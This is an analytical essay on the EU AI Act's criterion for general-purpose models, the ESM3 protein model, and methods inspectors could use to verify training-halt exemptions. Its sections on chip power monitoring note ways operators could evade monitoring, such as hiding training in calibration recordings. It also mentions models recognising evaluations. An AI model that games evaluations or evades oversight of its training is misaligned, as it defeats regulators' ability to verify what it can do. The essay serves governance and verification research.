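The Commission based the criterion on two recitals, which are explanatory passages at the start of the Act. Under Recital 98, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (weights) and was trained on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of general models, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

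The compute threshold is a proxy for the billion parameters. The Commission checked it against eight existing models, mostly using the usual rule of thumb to estimate their training compute. A language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the threshold. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under it. Developers make their own estimates, which may be off by up to 30 per cent.

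The draft was stricter than the final text. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, the draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and referred to generating text or images. A model over the threshold would have been presumed general-purpose unless its developer proved otherwise. Orrick notes that the final text no longer mentions a presumption. Bird & Bird, another law firm, still calls the criterion a "rebuttable presumption" in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. In a dispute, a presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, while an indication is only one piece of evidence.

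### The reason for choosing language, and the exceptions

In paragraph 19 the Commission explains why it chose these modalities. Models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It concedes that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many different pictures and clips from a text request.

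Much of the evidence from image generators and game agents supports the claim about language. Chu and colleagues separated image generators from their language models, and the generators could not answer simple questions. DeepMind's game agent could hold a conversation only after its developers rebuilt it on Gemini.

But communication, knowledge storage and reasoning are different abilities, and only communication clearly requires an output. A robot model built on a language model may keep much of that model's knowledge even after a developer deletes its text rows. If the criterion is meant to find models with such knowledge, "can generate language" should refer to what the weights hold. The definition in Article 3(63) also supports this reading, since it applies regardless of how a developer places the model on the market. On this reading, an output mask in the finished product should not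 affect whether the model meets the criterion, although the guidelines include no example with a mask.

Under paragraph 20, a model that meets the criterion is exceptionally not general-purpose if it lacks generality or can't perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that fails the criterion is exceptionally general-purpose if it has both. The final decision therefore depends on the range of tasks, and compute and modality are a quick way to sort ordinary cases.

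### Where modality decides and where the range of tasks does

The Commission gives ten examples. One is an ordinary language model with 10^24 FLOP of training on a broad range of text, which it considers likely to be general-purpose. The other nine are out of scope:

| What the model does | Training compute | Does the Commission say it meets the criterion? | What keeps it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes text, but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | Compute, confirmed by narrow range |
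| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes, generates text | Narrow range |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes, generates speech | Narrow range |
| Sharpens images | 10^24 | Yes, generates images | Narrow range |
| Repairs damaged images | 10^24 | Yes, generates images | Narrow range |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No, none of the listed outputs | Modality, confirmed by narrow range |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No, none of the listed outputs | Modality, confirmed by narrow range |
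| Composes music from prompts that include lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, sings words | Narrow range |
| Makes sound effects | 10^24 | Yes, produces poor speech | Narrow range |

Output modality indicates the right answer in only two of the nine cases, the game player and the weather model, and in both the Commission also refers to the narrow range of tasks. In six cases the output test gives the wrong answer, and considering the range of tasks corrects it. A transcription model, for example, writes fluent English, but the wording comes from the speech it transcribes, so its output is little evidence of what else it can do.

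The Commission counts the sound-effects model as generating language, even though its speech doesn't stay consistent over even a brief conversation. The criterion therefore sets no minimum quality, and Gato's remark about Marseille would count, as would the rambling of a textless speech model. The Commission deals with poor quality later, when it asks what the model can do competently. This approach works well, but it depends on having that second test, and a plain ban on language output would leave open how to treat poor language.

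None of the ten examples covers a model that fails the criterion but is still general-purpose. They show developers how the Commission would decide that a narrow model is not general-purpose even though it generates language, but not how it would recognise a broad model as general-purpose if it does not generate language.

The Commission's video game example also assumes a model that cannot generate text. Such models are becoming less common, and SIMA 2, Lumine and Game-TARS all write their reasoning as text. A similar game agent trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would meet the criterion, and its developer would have to show that its range of tasks was narrow.

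### An input in a list of outputs

Bird & Bird describe the second part of the criterion as a list of "output modalities". That is accurate for language, but "text-to-image" and "text-to-video" also specify the input. A network that continues a video from its earlier frames, or generates the next frame of a game from the player's button presses, outputs video but is not text-to-video. The criterion, read literally, excludes such a network even if it uses the same video decoder as a model that takes text prompts.

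The Commission did not apply this distinction strictly itself. It counts its example models for sharpening and repairing images as meeting the criterion because they "can generate images", although it mentions no text prompt in either example. The wording resembles the draft's and may be left over from it. Both models are still out of scope because their range is narrow, but a developer of a broader image-to-image model could quote either passage.

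PIXAR reads and writes text as pictures. A much larger model of this kind could write essays in English, but its output would be pixels, which are neither text nor audio in the ordinary sense, and its input would be pictures. On a literal reading, it would meet neither part of the list. The Commission could still include it through paragraph 20, or argue that a picture of text is text.

Restoring an output also does not necessarily make a developer the model's provider. In a list of questions and answers, the European Commission says that a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. By the usual rule of thumb, Chameleon took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and a third of that is 1.3 × 10^23. Anole's developers restored Chameleon's image output with about one 29,000th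 of that threshold. Chameleon already generated text, so its status did not depend on images, but the figures show that a modification can restore an output while using far less compute than the threshold.

### No sign of a revision in 2026

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission promises to assess each case individually and has reserved the right to revise or withdraw the guidelines as technology changes. It mentions benchmarks in a footnote as a possible future test of generality.

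In April 2026 the Commission's answers still gave 10^23 FLOP, the same modalities and both exceptions. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from July, also gives 10^23. The changes it describes, which the EU made to the Act that month through the Digital Omnibus law, do not include the definition of a general-purpose model. The firm shortens the second part of the criterion to an ability to generate "language/images/audio", which is broader than the original because it would include instrumental music, whereas the guidelines include audio only as a form of language.

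According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. These can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first enforcement test came in October, over incidents at AI laboratories. So far, only commentators have debated the meaning of "generate language", mainly in relation to one model.

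### ESM3, a protein model made of tokens

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's amino acid sequence, folded structure and function. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how ESM3 turns each of these into tokens.

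Sequence is the simplest to tokenize, because each of the 20 standard amino acids has its own token. For structure, a small network matches the arrangement of an amino acid and its nearest neighbours in space to one of 4,096 codebook entries, much as an image tokenizer does with a patch of a picture. Another network converts the structure tokens back into atom positions.

The models that draw and speak usually put everything in one long row. ESM3 has parallel rows, called tracks, so the 40th amino acid, for example, has a sequence token, a structure token and several function tokens at the same position. The network adds their internal values, passes the sum through shared layers and uses a separate output head for each track. Like Omni-Diffusion, it learned by filling in blanks. The blanks could fall on any track, so ESM3 can predict structure from sequence, sequence from structure, or a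 whole protein from a few fragments of each.

ESM3's best-known product is a green fluorescent protein that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the nearest known fluorescent protein. Hayes and colleagues estimate that natural evolution would need more than 500 million years to produce such a difference.

Whether ESM3 is general-purpose matters because a tool for designing proteins could also help someone design a harmful protein. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (May 2026), Taro Qureshi, Jacob Griffith and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that other researchers doubt whether current biological tools add much risk.

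### Two claims about ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines exclude ESM3 because it doesn't generate human language. Two of their factual claims need correcting, and the first correction changes what their remedies could achieve.

They write that even the smallest version, with 1.4 billion weights, used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and so exceeds the EU threshold tenfold. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale". The supplement to the journal version, Hayes et al. (2025), *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, lists the compute for each size:

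| Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Compared with the EU's 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, shorter training | 80 billion | 6.72 × 10^20 | 0.7% |
| 1.4 billion, longer training | 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7% |
| 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 25% |
| 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 times |

The last row matches the rule of thumb, since 6 × 98.5 billion × 1.8 trillion is about 1.06 × 10^24. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* also reports this compute for the model with 98 billion weights. The version anyone can download is the smallest size, with the longer training, so the paper's compute figure is about 400 times too high for it.

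Qureshi and colleagues analyzed the open version because it is the easiest for a bad actor to copy and run. That version falls below the criterion's compute threshold, so it fails however "language" is defined. Only the largest ESM3 meets the threshold, and outsiders can use it only through EvolutionaryScale's service, which filters requests for safety. The draft's threshold of 10^22 would also have included the middle version but not the open one.

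The second claim is that ESM3 "receives no human-language input at any stage". This is too strong, and the same paper mentions elsewhere that a user can prompt the model with keywords. The function track starts as English:

1. A program collects the descriptions that biologists have attached to each part of a protein in public databases.
2. It counts which of 68,103 keywords, each one or two words long, appear in them, and gives rarer keywords more weight.
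3. It reduces the resulting list to 64 yes-or-no values, which make eight tokens with 256 possible values each.

A user can supply such keywords directly. In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues asked ESM3 for a shortened version of trypsin, a digestive enzyme. They gave it the three amino acids that catalyse the enzyme's reaction, keywords describing trypsin, and a length of 150 amino acids, compared with 223 in the natural enzyme. Only the keywords specified the overall fold, and according to a computer prediction, ESM3's protein had the correct one. EvolutionaryScale evidently considers the keywords important, because it removed 9,462 of them, or 14 per cent, from the open version so that users could not ask for proteins related to viruses or toxins.

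ESM3 also outputs words. It can predict the function tokens of an unfamiliar protein, which a small separate network turns back into keywords. The largest version also learned to fill in missing terms from a list of 40,000 names of species and other biological groups.

Qureshi and colleagues are still probably right that ESM3 does not generate language in the Commission's sense, although one of their reasons is wrong. The keywords it outputs have no order, so it can't form a sentence with them, and the words come from the database. Under the fixed-decoder condition, ESM3 resembles the game player whose 18 joystick actions each printed a ready-made sentence, except that it chooses from a far longer list of much shorter entries. It can label a protein but can't answer a question about anything else.

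The keywords do weaken their further argument that ESM3 differs from text-to-image models, which at least take human language as input. The largest ESM3 can turn a short written description into a three-dimensional shape, which is fairly similar to turning one into a picture. ESM3 stays outside the criterion because the Commission listed images and video but not molecules.

### Could protein sequences count as language?

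Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, had proposed a way to include the model six months earlier. In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) correctly attributes the 10^24 FLOP to the largest version and argues that it already meets both parts of the criterion. Paragraph 17 requires a model to "generate language" but does not specify human language. Amino acids combine into meaningful sequences, much as words do, and people in the field often call proteins and DNA languages. The subtitle of *Biological AI models* (2026), from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, presents research on 480 such models as a way to use "the languages of life".

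A title is weak evidence for the meaning of a legal text, but the footnote about code supports Hopkins somewhat better. The Commission counts Python as language even though it is not a human language in the sense that English is, so "language" in the guidelines is somewhat wider than "natural language".

The criterion is hard to extend to proteins. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one per amino acid, but if that were enough to make it text, a chess model that printed its moves in standard notation would also generate text, and the Commission says that a chess model does not meet the criterion. The Commission's reason for choosing language also fits proteins poorly, because a natural protein sequence describes only a protein, while people can use English to explain a tax law, a recipe or a plan of attack, or code to lay out a calculation.

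Hopkins's other argument relies on the exception in paragraph 20 for unusually general models. The largest ESM3 model can design sequences, predict structures, label functions and improve an existing protein, and other software can build on all of these. She compares this to the communication, knowledge and reasoning that the Commission values in language models. She also argues that biological models combine well. For example, one might propose a viral genome and another might predict how dangerous it would be.

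The Act is much less clear here. It does not specify whether breadth within one field is enough, and the Commission's examples support different answers. An image generator qualifies because it can draw many different things, but the Commission treats composing music as a narrow set of tasks, even though a music generator can compose many different songs. ESM3 could be compared with either. Its tasks differ from each other more than one song differs from another, but they all concern proteins, while pictures can be about any subject.

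Qureshi and colleagues argue that the examples rule out this route, because if a model that sings lyrics doesn't qualify, a model without any human language can't either. This doesn't follow, because the music model is excluded for its narrow range, and the exception is for models that have a wide range but don't meet the compute or modality criteria. They also quote the example about "physical systems", which could describe proteins, but the Commission excludes such a model only if it performs a narrow set of tasks.

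Hopkins would rather have the Commission publish a general clarification than decide model by model. Separate decisions could be inconsistent, and models that nobody brought to the Commission's attention would stay unregulated.

### What the proposed remedies would reach

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Act allows designation below 10^25 FLOP, and its list of factors to consider includes whether a model handles biological sequences.
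- The Commission could revise the guidelines by dropping the language requirement, adding an exception to it, or recognising models with a wide range of tasks within one field.
- The EU could amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without first being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses or its planned legislation on biotechnology.

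They consider designation the easiest option in the short term and would combine it with a revision of the guidelines, which needs no new legislation. But if the Commission dropped the language requirement and kept the compute threshold, only the largest ESM3 model would meet the threshold. The open version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, would still fall short of it by a factor of 37.

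The Commission could in principle designate the open version, because the exception in paragraph 20 applies to models that fail the compute criterion as well as the modality criterion. It would then have to show that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models, which would be difficult. EvolutionaryScale filtered viral and toxin-related proteins out of the model's training data, and its predictions about mutations in viral proteins became much worse, with the correlation between prediction and measurement falling from 0.28 to 0.17. Rules written specifically for biological tools look more promising for small models, since they could depend on what a model does with dangerous proteins, regardless of its compute or whether it generates language.

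### The Commission's case for a simple test

The criterion works badly for ESM3, but the Commission designed it for a different problem, which is that developers, many of them small, have to decide for themselves whether they are covered. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which in 2025 had found at least 201 models with the necessary compute and 126 more that might have it. Testing each of them on a wide range of tasks would be slow, and people would first have to agree on the tasks. The Commission says a precise list of capabilities is not feasible.

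By contrast, a developer normally knows a model's compute and modality before the training run starts. The criterion also classifies the great majority of large models correctly, because most of them are language models or image generators. A mistake does little harm, since a company wrongly included can point to its model's narrow range and only has to write some extra documents until the matter is settled.

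Wrongly excluding a general-purpose model is harder to correct than wrongly including a narrow one. Developers have good reason to invoke the exception for a transcription model that meets the criterion, but no reason to announce that a model that fails it is exceptionally general. The Commission or an outsider therefore has to find such a model and make the case, as Hopkins and Qureshi and colleagues tried to do.

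The same weakness would matter far more in an exemption from a training halt. The EU reasonably treats language as a sign of generality, but a model that can't generate language isn't necessarily narrow. If a treaty copied only the EU's modality test, a broad model without language could be trained without limit. If it also copied the exception, inspectors would again have to judge how general a model is, which the phrase "cannot output natural language" was meant to make unnecessary.

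### Laws that name no modality, and laws that list several

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not mention modality. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, and its main duties start above 10^26 operations of training. "Generality of output" could mean output in many modalities or on many subjects within one modality. A text-only chatbot surely has it, so the number of modalities can't be decisive. Whether a protein model has it is as unclear as under Article 3(63), but the main duties would not apply even to the largest ESM3 model, which was trained with about 1 per cent of the threshold compute. "Designed for" also makes the developer's purpose relevant, whereas the EU criterion concerns what the model can do.

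Laws on labelling AI-generated content list the modalities they cover. The EU's law covers synthetic audio, images, video and text, according to Mayer Brown. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information. California's AI Transparency Act lists text, images, video and audio in its definition of a generative system, but requires a hidden label only in images, video and audio.

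A list works better in these laws because the duty concerns a particular piece of content. An inspector can open a file and see that it is a picture, without working out what else the model might have produced or could learn to produce. The borders between modalities still cause problems. In California, a chatbot's plain-text answer needs no hidden label, but a picture of a page with the same words on it needs one if an image model generated it.

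## What an inspector could test before granting an exemption

Unlike a labelling rule, which applies to a file that already exists, an exemption from a training halt may concern a model that doesn't exist yet, because the developer needs permission before the run starts. At that stage an inspector can read the plans, code and data, but has no finished model to test.

For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its technical agency demand checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) as well as the final model. The agency can also pause a run that shows worrying abilities. It could therefore grant an exemption provisionally and withdraw it if a checkpoint proved able to output natural language.

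The agency might also ask for a small trial version first. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so even if the small model can't write, a larger one might be able to.

### Reading the tokenizer and the output head

The quickest test shows whether the model has a direct way to output text. An inspector can run it in minutes with only the tokenizer's files and the dimensions of the output head.

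Checking a model's vocabulary for text tokens can mislead an inspector about whether the model can output language. OpenVLA has 31,744 text tokens but scored zero on most of the language tests it took. FDM-1 can press every letter on a keyboard, even though it has no text tokens. A developer could also rename the token for "the" as "gripper 17" in the tokenizer's files without changing how the model works. To catch that, the inspector has to run the tokenizer on some of the training data and see what each token number stands for.

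### Reviewing the code and the data

The MIRI draft requires a developer to show the agency all the training code and data for a run above 10^22 FLOP. Agency staff work under supervision, log their access and take no data away. If the developer withholds data, the agency can refuse the run.

The code shows whether the run starts from random weights or from an existing model. This matters for robots. The data for a robot run built on Gemma 3 might contain almost no text, because Google had already trained the starting weights on text. An exemption clause should name starting weights, because the draft's list of required documents doesn't mention them, although the agency may ask for more material.

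The inspector would search the data for language in every form, including typing in screen recordings and signs and speech in videos. They could run character and speech recognition on a random sample, much as a fixed decoder would later read the model's outputs.

It is harder to show that the developer trained only on the declared data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* mentions methods for tying a model to its training data but says they need more research before they can be used. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, say that enforcement of compute rules relies on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training. They propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*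 (2025) suggests that secure hardware could let developers show that they used or avoided particular datasets.

Scher described a simpler idea in his talk, which is to rerun part of the work. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals. The inspector picks a stretch at random, repeats the training from the earlier copy on the declared data, and checks that the result matches the later copy. If a share f of the stretches used other data, the chance of catching at least one in k random picks is

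1 − (1 − f)^k.

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-weight robot model secretly swaps text into 1 per cent of a run of 10^24 FLOP. That is about 24 billion tokens, the same amount the draft would let the developer use afterwards without approval. An inspector who reruns 300 stretches of the run has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that contains swapped text. If the run has 10,000 stretches, this takes 3 per cent of the original computation. The method works only if the chips reproduce their results closely enough for a small swap to be detected.

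### What measurements of chips can add

Inspectors could try to avoid this intrusion by measuring the chips' power use from outside. When a model is being trained rather than just run, the chips process a batch of data, work backwards through the network and then update the weights. The update causes a short, distinctive dip in power use.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished between training, ordinary use of a trained model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own readings, such as temperature and memory use, and distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy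 on nine types of chip. The operator's software could forge these readings, so this approach needs tamper-resistant hardware.

Neither result shows that an inspector could tell language training from other training. All 17 AI models that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded were language models. Rahman and Tajdari included an image classifier as well as the language models GPT-2 and BERT, but put all three in one class, "training".

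Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, came closer. They recorded 3,430 training jobs on a university cluster, covering image networks, networks for graph data and two language models, BERT and DistilBERT. With 60 seconds of readings, their best classifier correctly identified which of 26 network designs a job used in 93 per cent of cases.

This result is encouraging but dated. The image networks in that collection had a different structure from the language models, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising that difference without detecting language. Many image, robot and protein models now use transformers, the same broad design as BERT. Also, nobody in the experiment was trying to hide anything.

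Models that use one vocabulary for everything pose a more basic obstacle, because they process words and gripper movements with the same arithmetic. If an operator replaced robot data with text and kept the sequences equally long, the power draw would probably change very little.

Measurements are more useful for detecting training that nobody declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a chip drew while doing only its permitted work (running a model or sitting idle) and flagged any later current that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of a whole data centre and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training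 runs.

An agency could use this to check that the owner of an exempt model had not started teaching it to write. There are two gaps:

- The reference recording has to be clean. Kimpson found that about 90 seconds of training hidden in a half-hour calibration recording could reduce detection of one disguised run from 100 per cent to zero, without causing false alarms that might have alerted the inspector.
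- Low-rank adaptation is the hardest training to spot when an operator mixes it with ordinary use. Gargiulo and Kulp caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, until they added a rule aimed at the power dip, which raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari caught their most difficult version only 43 per cent of the time.

Small clusters would not be monitored under the MIRI draft, which covers only groups of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Anole's developers restored Chameleon's ability to generate images using eight older chips.

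Power and heat measurements can also help identify a model in use. *Energon* (2025) reports up to 95 per cent accuracy in distinguishing four families of language transformer. Such measurements might reveal that a chip was running the wrong network, but not that someone had removed an output mask, since the network stays the same. Coarser figures, such as total training FLOP or the split between training and use, would probably reveal too little about covert development, according to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*.

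### Prompting the model and decoding its outputs

Once a checkpoint exists, the inspector can prompt it to write text. The inspector needs to run the weights without masks, filters or prompt rewriters, so access to the finished product isn't enough.

To test the fixed-decoder condition, an inspector could choose a simple decoder, such as a keyboard layout or a character reader with no dictionary, and then prepare 20 varied requests. Each request should call for words it doesn't contain, so that copying the request won't help. A judge then sees one decoded reply at a time and tries to pick the request it answers. Guessing would be right about one time in 20. If the judge is right 15 times out of 20, the model is writing text that suits the request.

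A high score is close to conclusive evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score proves little. Some of the zeros in Chu and colleagues' card tests, for example, occurred because the task was unfamiliar. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that current evaluations are unreliable when a model recognises that it is being tested, and treats scores only as grounds for further investigation. A weather model accepts only measurements, so an inspector has no obvious way to ask it questions.

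### Probing the internal values

A model that writes nothing may still have learned about language. To look for this, the inspector feeds it sentences, or pictures or recordings of sentences, and saves the internal values h from one layer. The inspector then fits a small classifier, called a probe:

p(y) = softmax(W · h + b).

Here y is a feature, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, W and b are the only weights the probe learns, and softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If the probe predicts y well for new sentences, the layer's values contain information about that feature.

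The result means little without a comparison to an untrained network of the same design. A probe can score well even on an untrained network, because the network passes on some of its input and the probe can learn that certain words usually appear in plural sentences. If the probe is right 92 per cent of the time on the trained network and 85 per cent on the untrained one, training accounts for only seven percentage points.

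Probing also can't distinguish the ability to read language from the ability to write it. A robot that understands "put the cups on the shelf" should do well on a probe for singular and plural, whether or not it could write the sentence. Qwen-Image-2.1's generator likewise received information about answers it never wrote. A poor result is also inconclusive, because the inspector may have chosen the wrong layer or feature.

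This check needs deeper access than prompting, since the inspector must record values inside the network. It is probably best used to choose which models should get a longer and more expensive test.

### Training the model further on text

The retraining reading calls for a direct experiment. The inspector gives the candidate model a standard text tokenizer and new rows in its output head, and does the same to an untrained network of the same size and design. Both then train on the same text, up to a stated budget. At intervals the inspector measures how well each predicts text that neither has seen. The head start is

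R = D(untrained) / D(candidate),

where D is the number of text tokens that a network needs to reach a chosen level of error. If the untrained network needs 20 billion tokens and the candidate needs 4 billion, R is 5. The inspector should also compare the two at the end of the budget, because a candidate might learn quickly at first and then stop improving.

An R slightly above 1 does not necessarily mean that the candidate had learned any language, because training on almost anything might make a network better at learning. An agency could set the limit by first running the test on models that clearly were never trained on language, such as weather models.

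Chameleon's ability to produce pictures came back quickly, while it was hard to teach the *Deep Ignorance* models their missing topic, so the speed of learning seems informative. But those experiments concerned pictures and biological knowledge, so they don't give a suitable limit for language.

Poor training settings could make a capable model look harmless, as Anole's striped pictures showed. An inspector would therefore have to try several settings on both networks, and also try training only the new output rows. Five attempts on each network, at 10^22 FLOP per attempt, would use a tenth as much compute as an original training run of 10^24 FLOP. All ten attempts would take about ten weeks on 16 H100s.

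The developer might also have something that makes relearning much faster, such as the parent model that Aissi and colleagues merged with π0.5. A fair test would give the inspector any related weights that the developer has or that anyone can download. Nearly every robot model built on an open language model would then fail, which is the right result if the concern is what the owner could later do with the model.

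### Six models compared

The table applies the five checks to six models. "Yes" means the inspector would find language. "Likely" and "unlikely" are predictions based on how each model learned.

| Model | Vocabulary | Training data | Prompting | Probing | Further training | Do the checks disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato-like controller | Yes | Yes | Yes, poor English | Likely | Likely | No |
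| Any-to-any model with text masked | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the mask is off | Likely | Likely | Only if the mask stays on |
| Image generator without its language model | No | Yes, captions and signs | No, it only copies | Likely | Unknown | Yes |
| Keyboard agent like FDM-1 | No, only keys | Yes, typing and transcripts | Unknown | Likely | Likely | Yes |
| Protein model like ESM3 | Keywords only | Keywords only | No sentences | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only about the keywords |
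| Weather model | No | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |

For four of the six models, an inspector would reach the same answer by reading the vocabulary as by reviewing the training data. The other two, the image generator and the keyboard agent, have no text tokens but have trained on plenty of language.

The keyboard agent is the more serious case because an inspector who read only its vocabulary would exempt it. For the image generator, the disagreement is partly about what to inspect, since a probe would pick up language from the language model that supplies the generator's instructions. An agency could reasonably exempt the generator's training and still refuse to let the developer train that language model.

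### Other ways to define an exemption

If output type is such an uneven guide, a drafter might prefer to define the exemption by something else.

An inspector could require a declared task. In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, a commenter suggested that researchers should have to name a specific task, such as driving a car or predicting protein interactions, and that a task as broad as predicting text should not qualify. The suggestion was about the draft's limits on research, but it would suit training exemptions too. The commenter offered it as one of several "bad ideas to spur better ideas". Another was to ban any system that other researchers could copy into a new field and use successfully there.

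A co-author of the draft replied that they didn't yet have good answers about the details of the research restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still leaves open which research to restrict.

A declared task can allow too much, because a short description can cover an enormous range of behaviour. "Predicting the next key press or mouse movement" sounds as specific as predicting protein interactions, but it describes nearly everything people do on a computer. By contrast, a strict version of the copying test might ban most of the useful models that an exemption is meant to protect, since transformers already work well in many fields.

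A drafter could instead measure the range of tasks that a model performs, as paragraph 20 of the EU guidelines does in exceptional cases. This comes closest to what people mean by "general". But somebody has to choose the tasks, and inspectors can test a model only once it exists. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers who advise companies on AI, also warn in *Beyond FLOPs* that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. A company planning an expensive training run does need to know beforehand whether it is legal.

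The domain of the training data is easier to judge in advance, and American rules already use it. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the US Treasury prohibits certain investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but sets a stricter limit of 10^24 for systems trained on "primarily biological sequence data". An exemption would instead use the domain to loosen a rule.

That reversal makes "primarily" a loophole. If a 70-billion-weight model trained with 10^24 FLOP drew 60 per cent of its tokens from proteins and 40 per cent from English, it would train on about 950 billion tokens of English, 27 times as much plain text as Gato. Even a limit of 1 per cent would allow 24 billion. A drafter would do better to cap the number of text tokens rather than their share, and to count speech, subtitles and recorded typing as well. The main weakness is still that such a cap would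 deny the exemption to models that only need to read text.

Permitting only certain outputs on a certain device, such as steering commands for one type of car, avoids that problem. The car may take spoken directions as long as its output goes only to the wheels and brakes. But like any limit on connections, the rule fails once somebody copies the weights. In a data centre, the chips would have to prove which model they were running. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* compares this requirement to digital rights management (the software locks on films and music), which has a poor record.

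Of the four, the data criterion best fits the weights reading, because it concerns where a model's language would come from and inspectors can apply it before the run. The device rule suits products that would become useless if someone removed their language ability.

### Keeping output type as a first filter

There is still a good case for looking at output type first. The check takes little work, the developer can state the output type before spending anything on training, and most of the largest models would fail because they write text. The agency could then reserve its data reviews and training tests for the few models that remain.

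This works only if inspectors use the filter to refuse exemptions, never to grant them. In the table, reading the vocabulary led to two mistakes, both of which missed language, and a later data review would catch them. Wrongly failing a model does less damage. A speech transcriber would fail the filter despite its narrow range, but its developer could apply for a carve-out based on its task, and most transcribers need far less than 10^24 FLOP.

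The developer of a large weather model and the developer of a keyboard agent would both pass the filter in minutes and then have to open their data to the inspector. The weather model's data should contain little besides measurements, while the keyboard agent's would include years of recorded typing.
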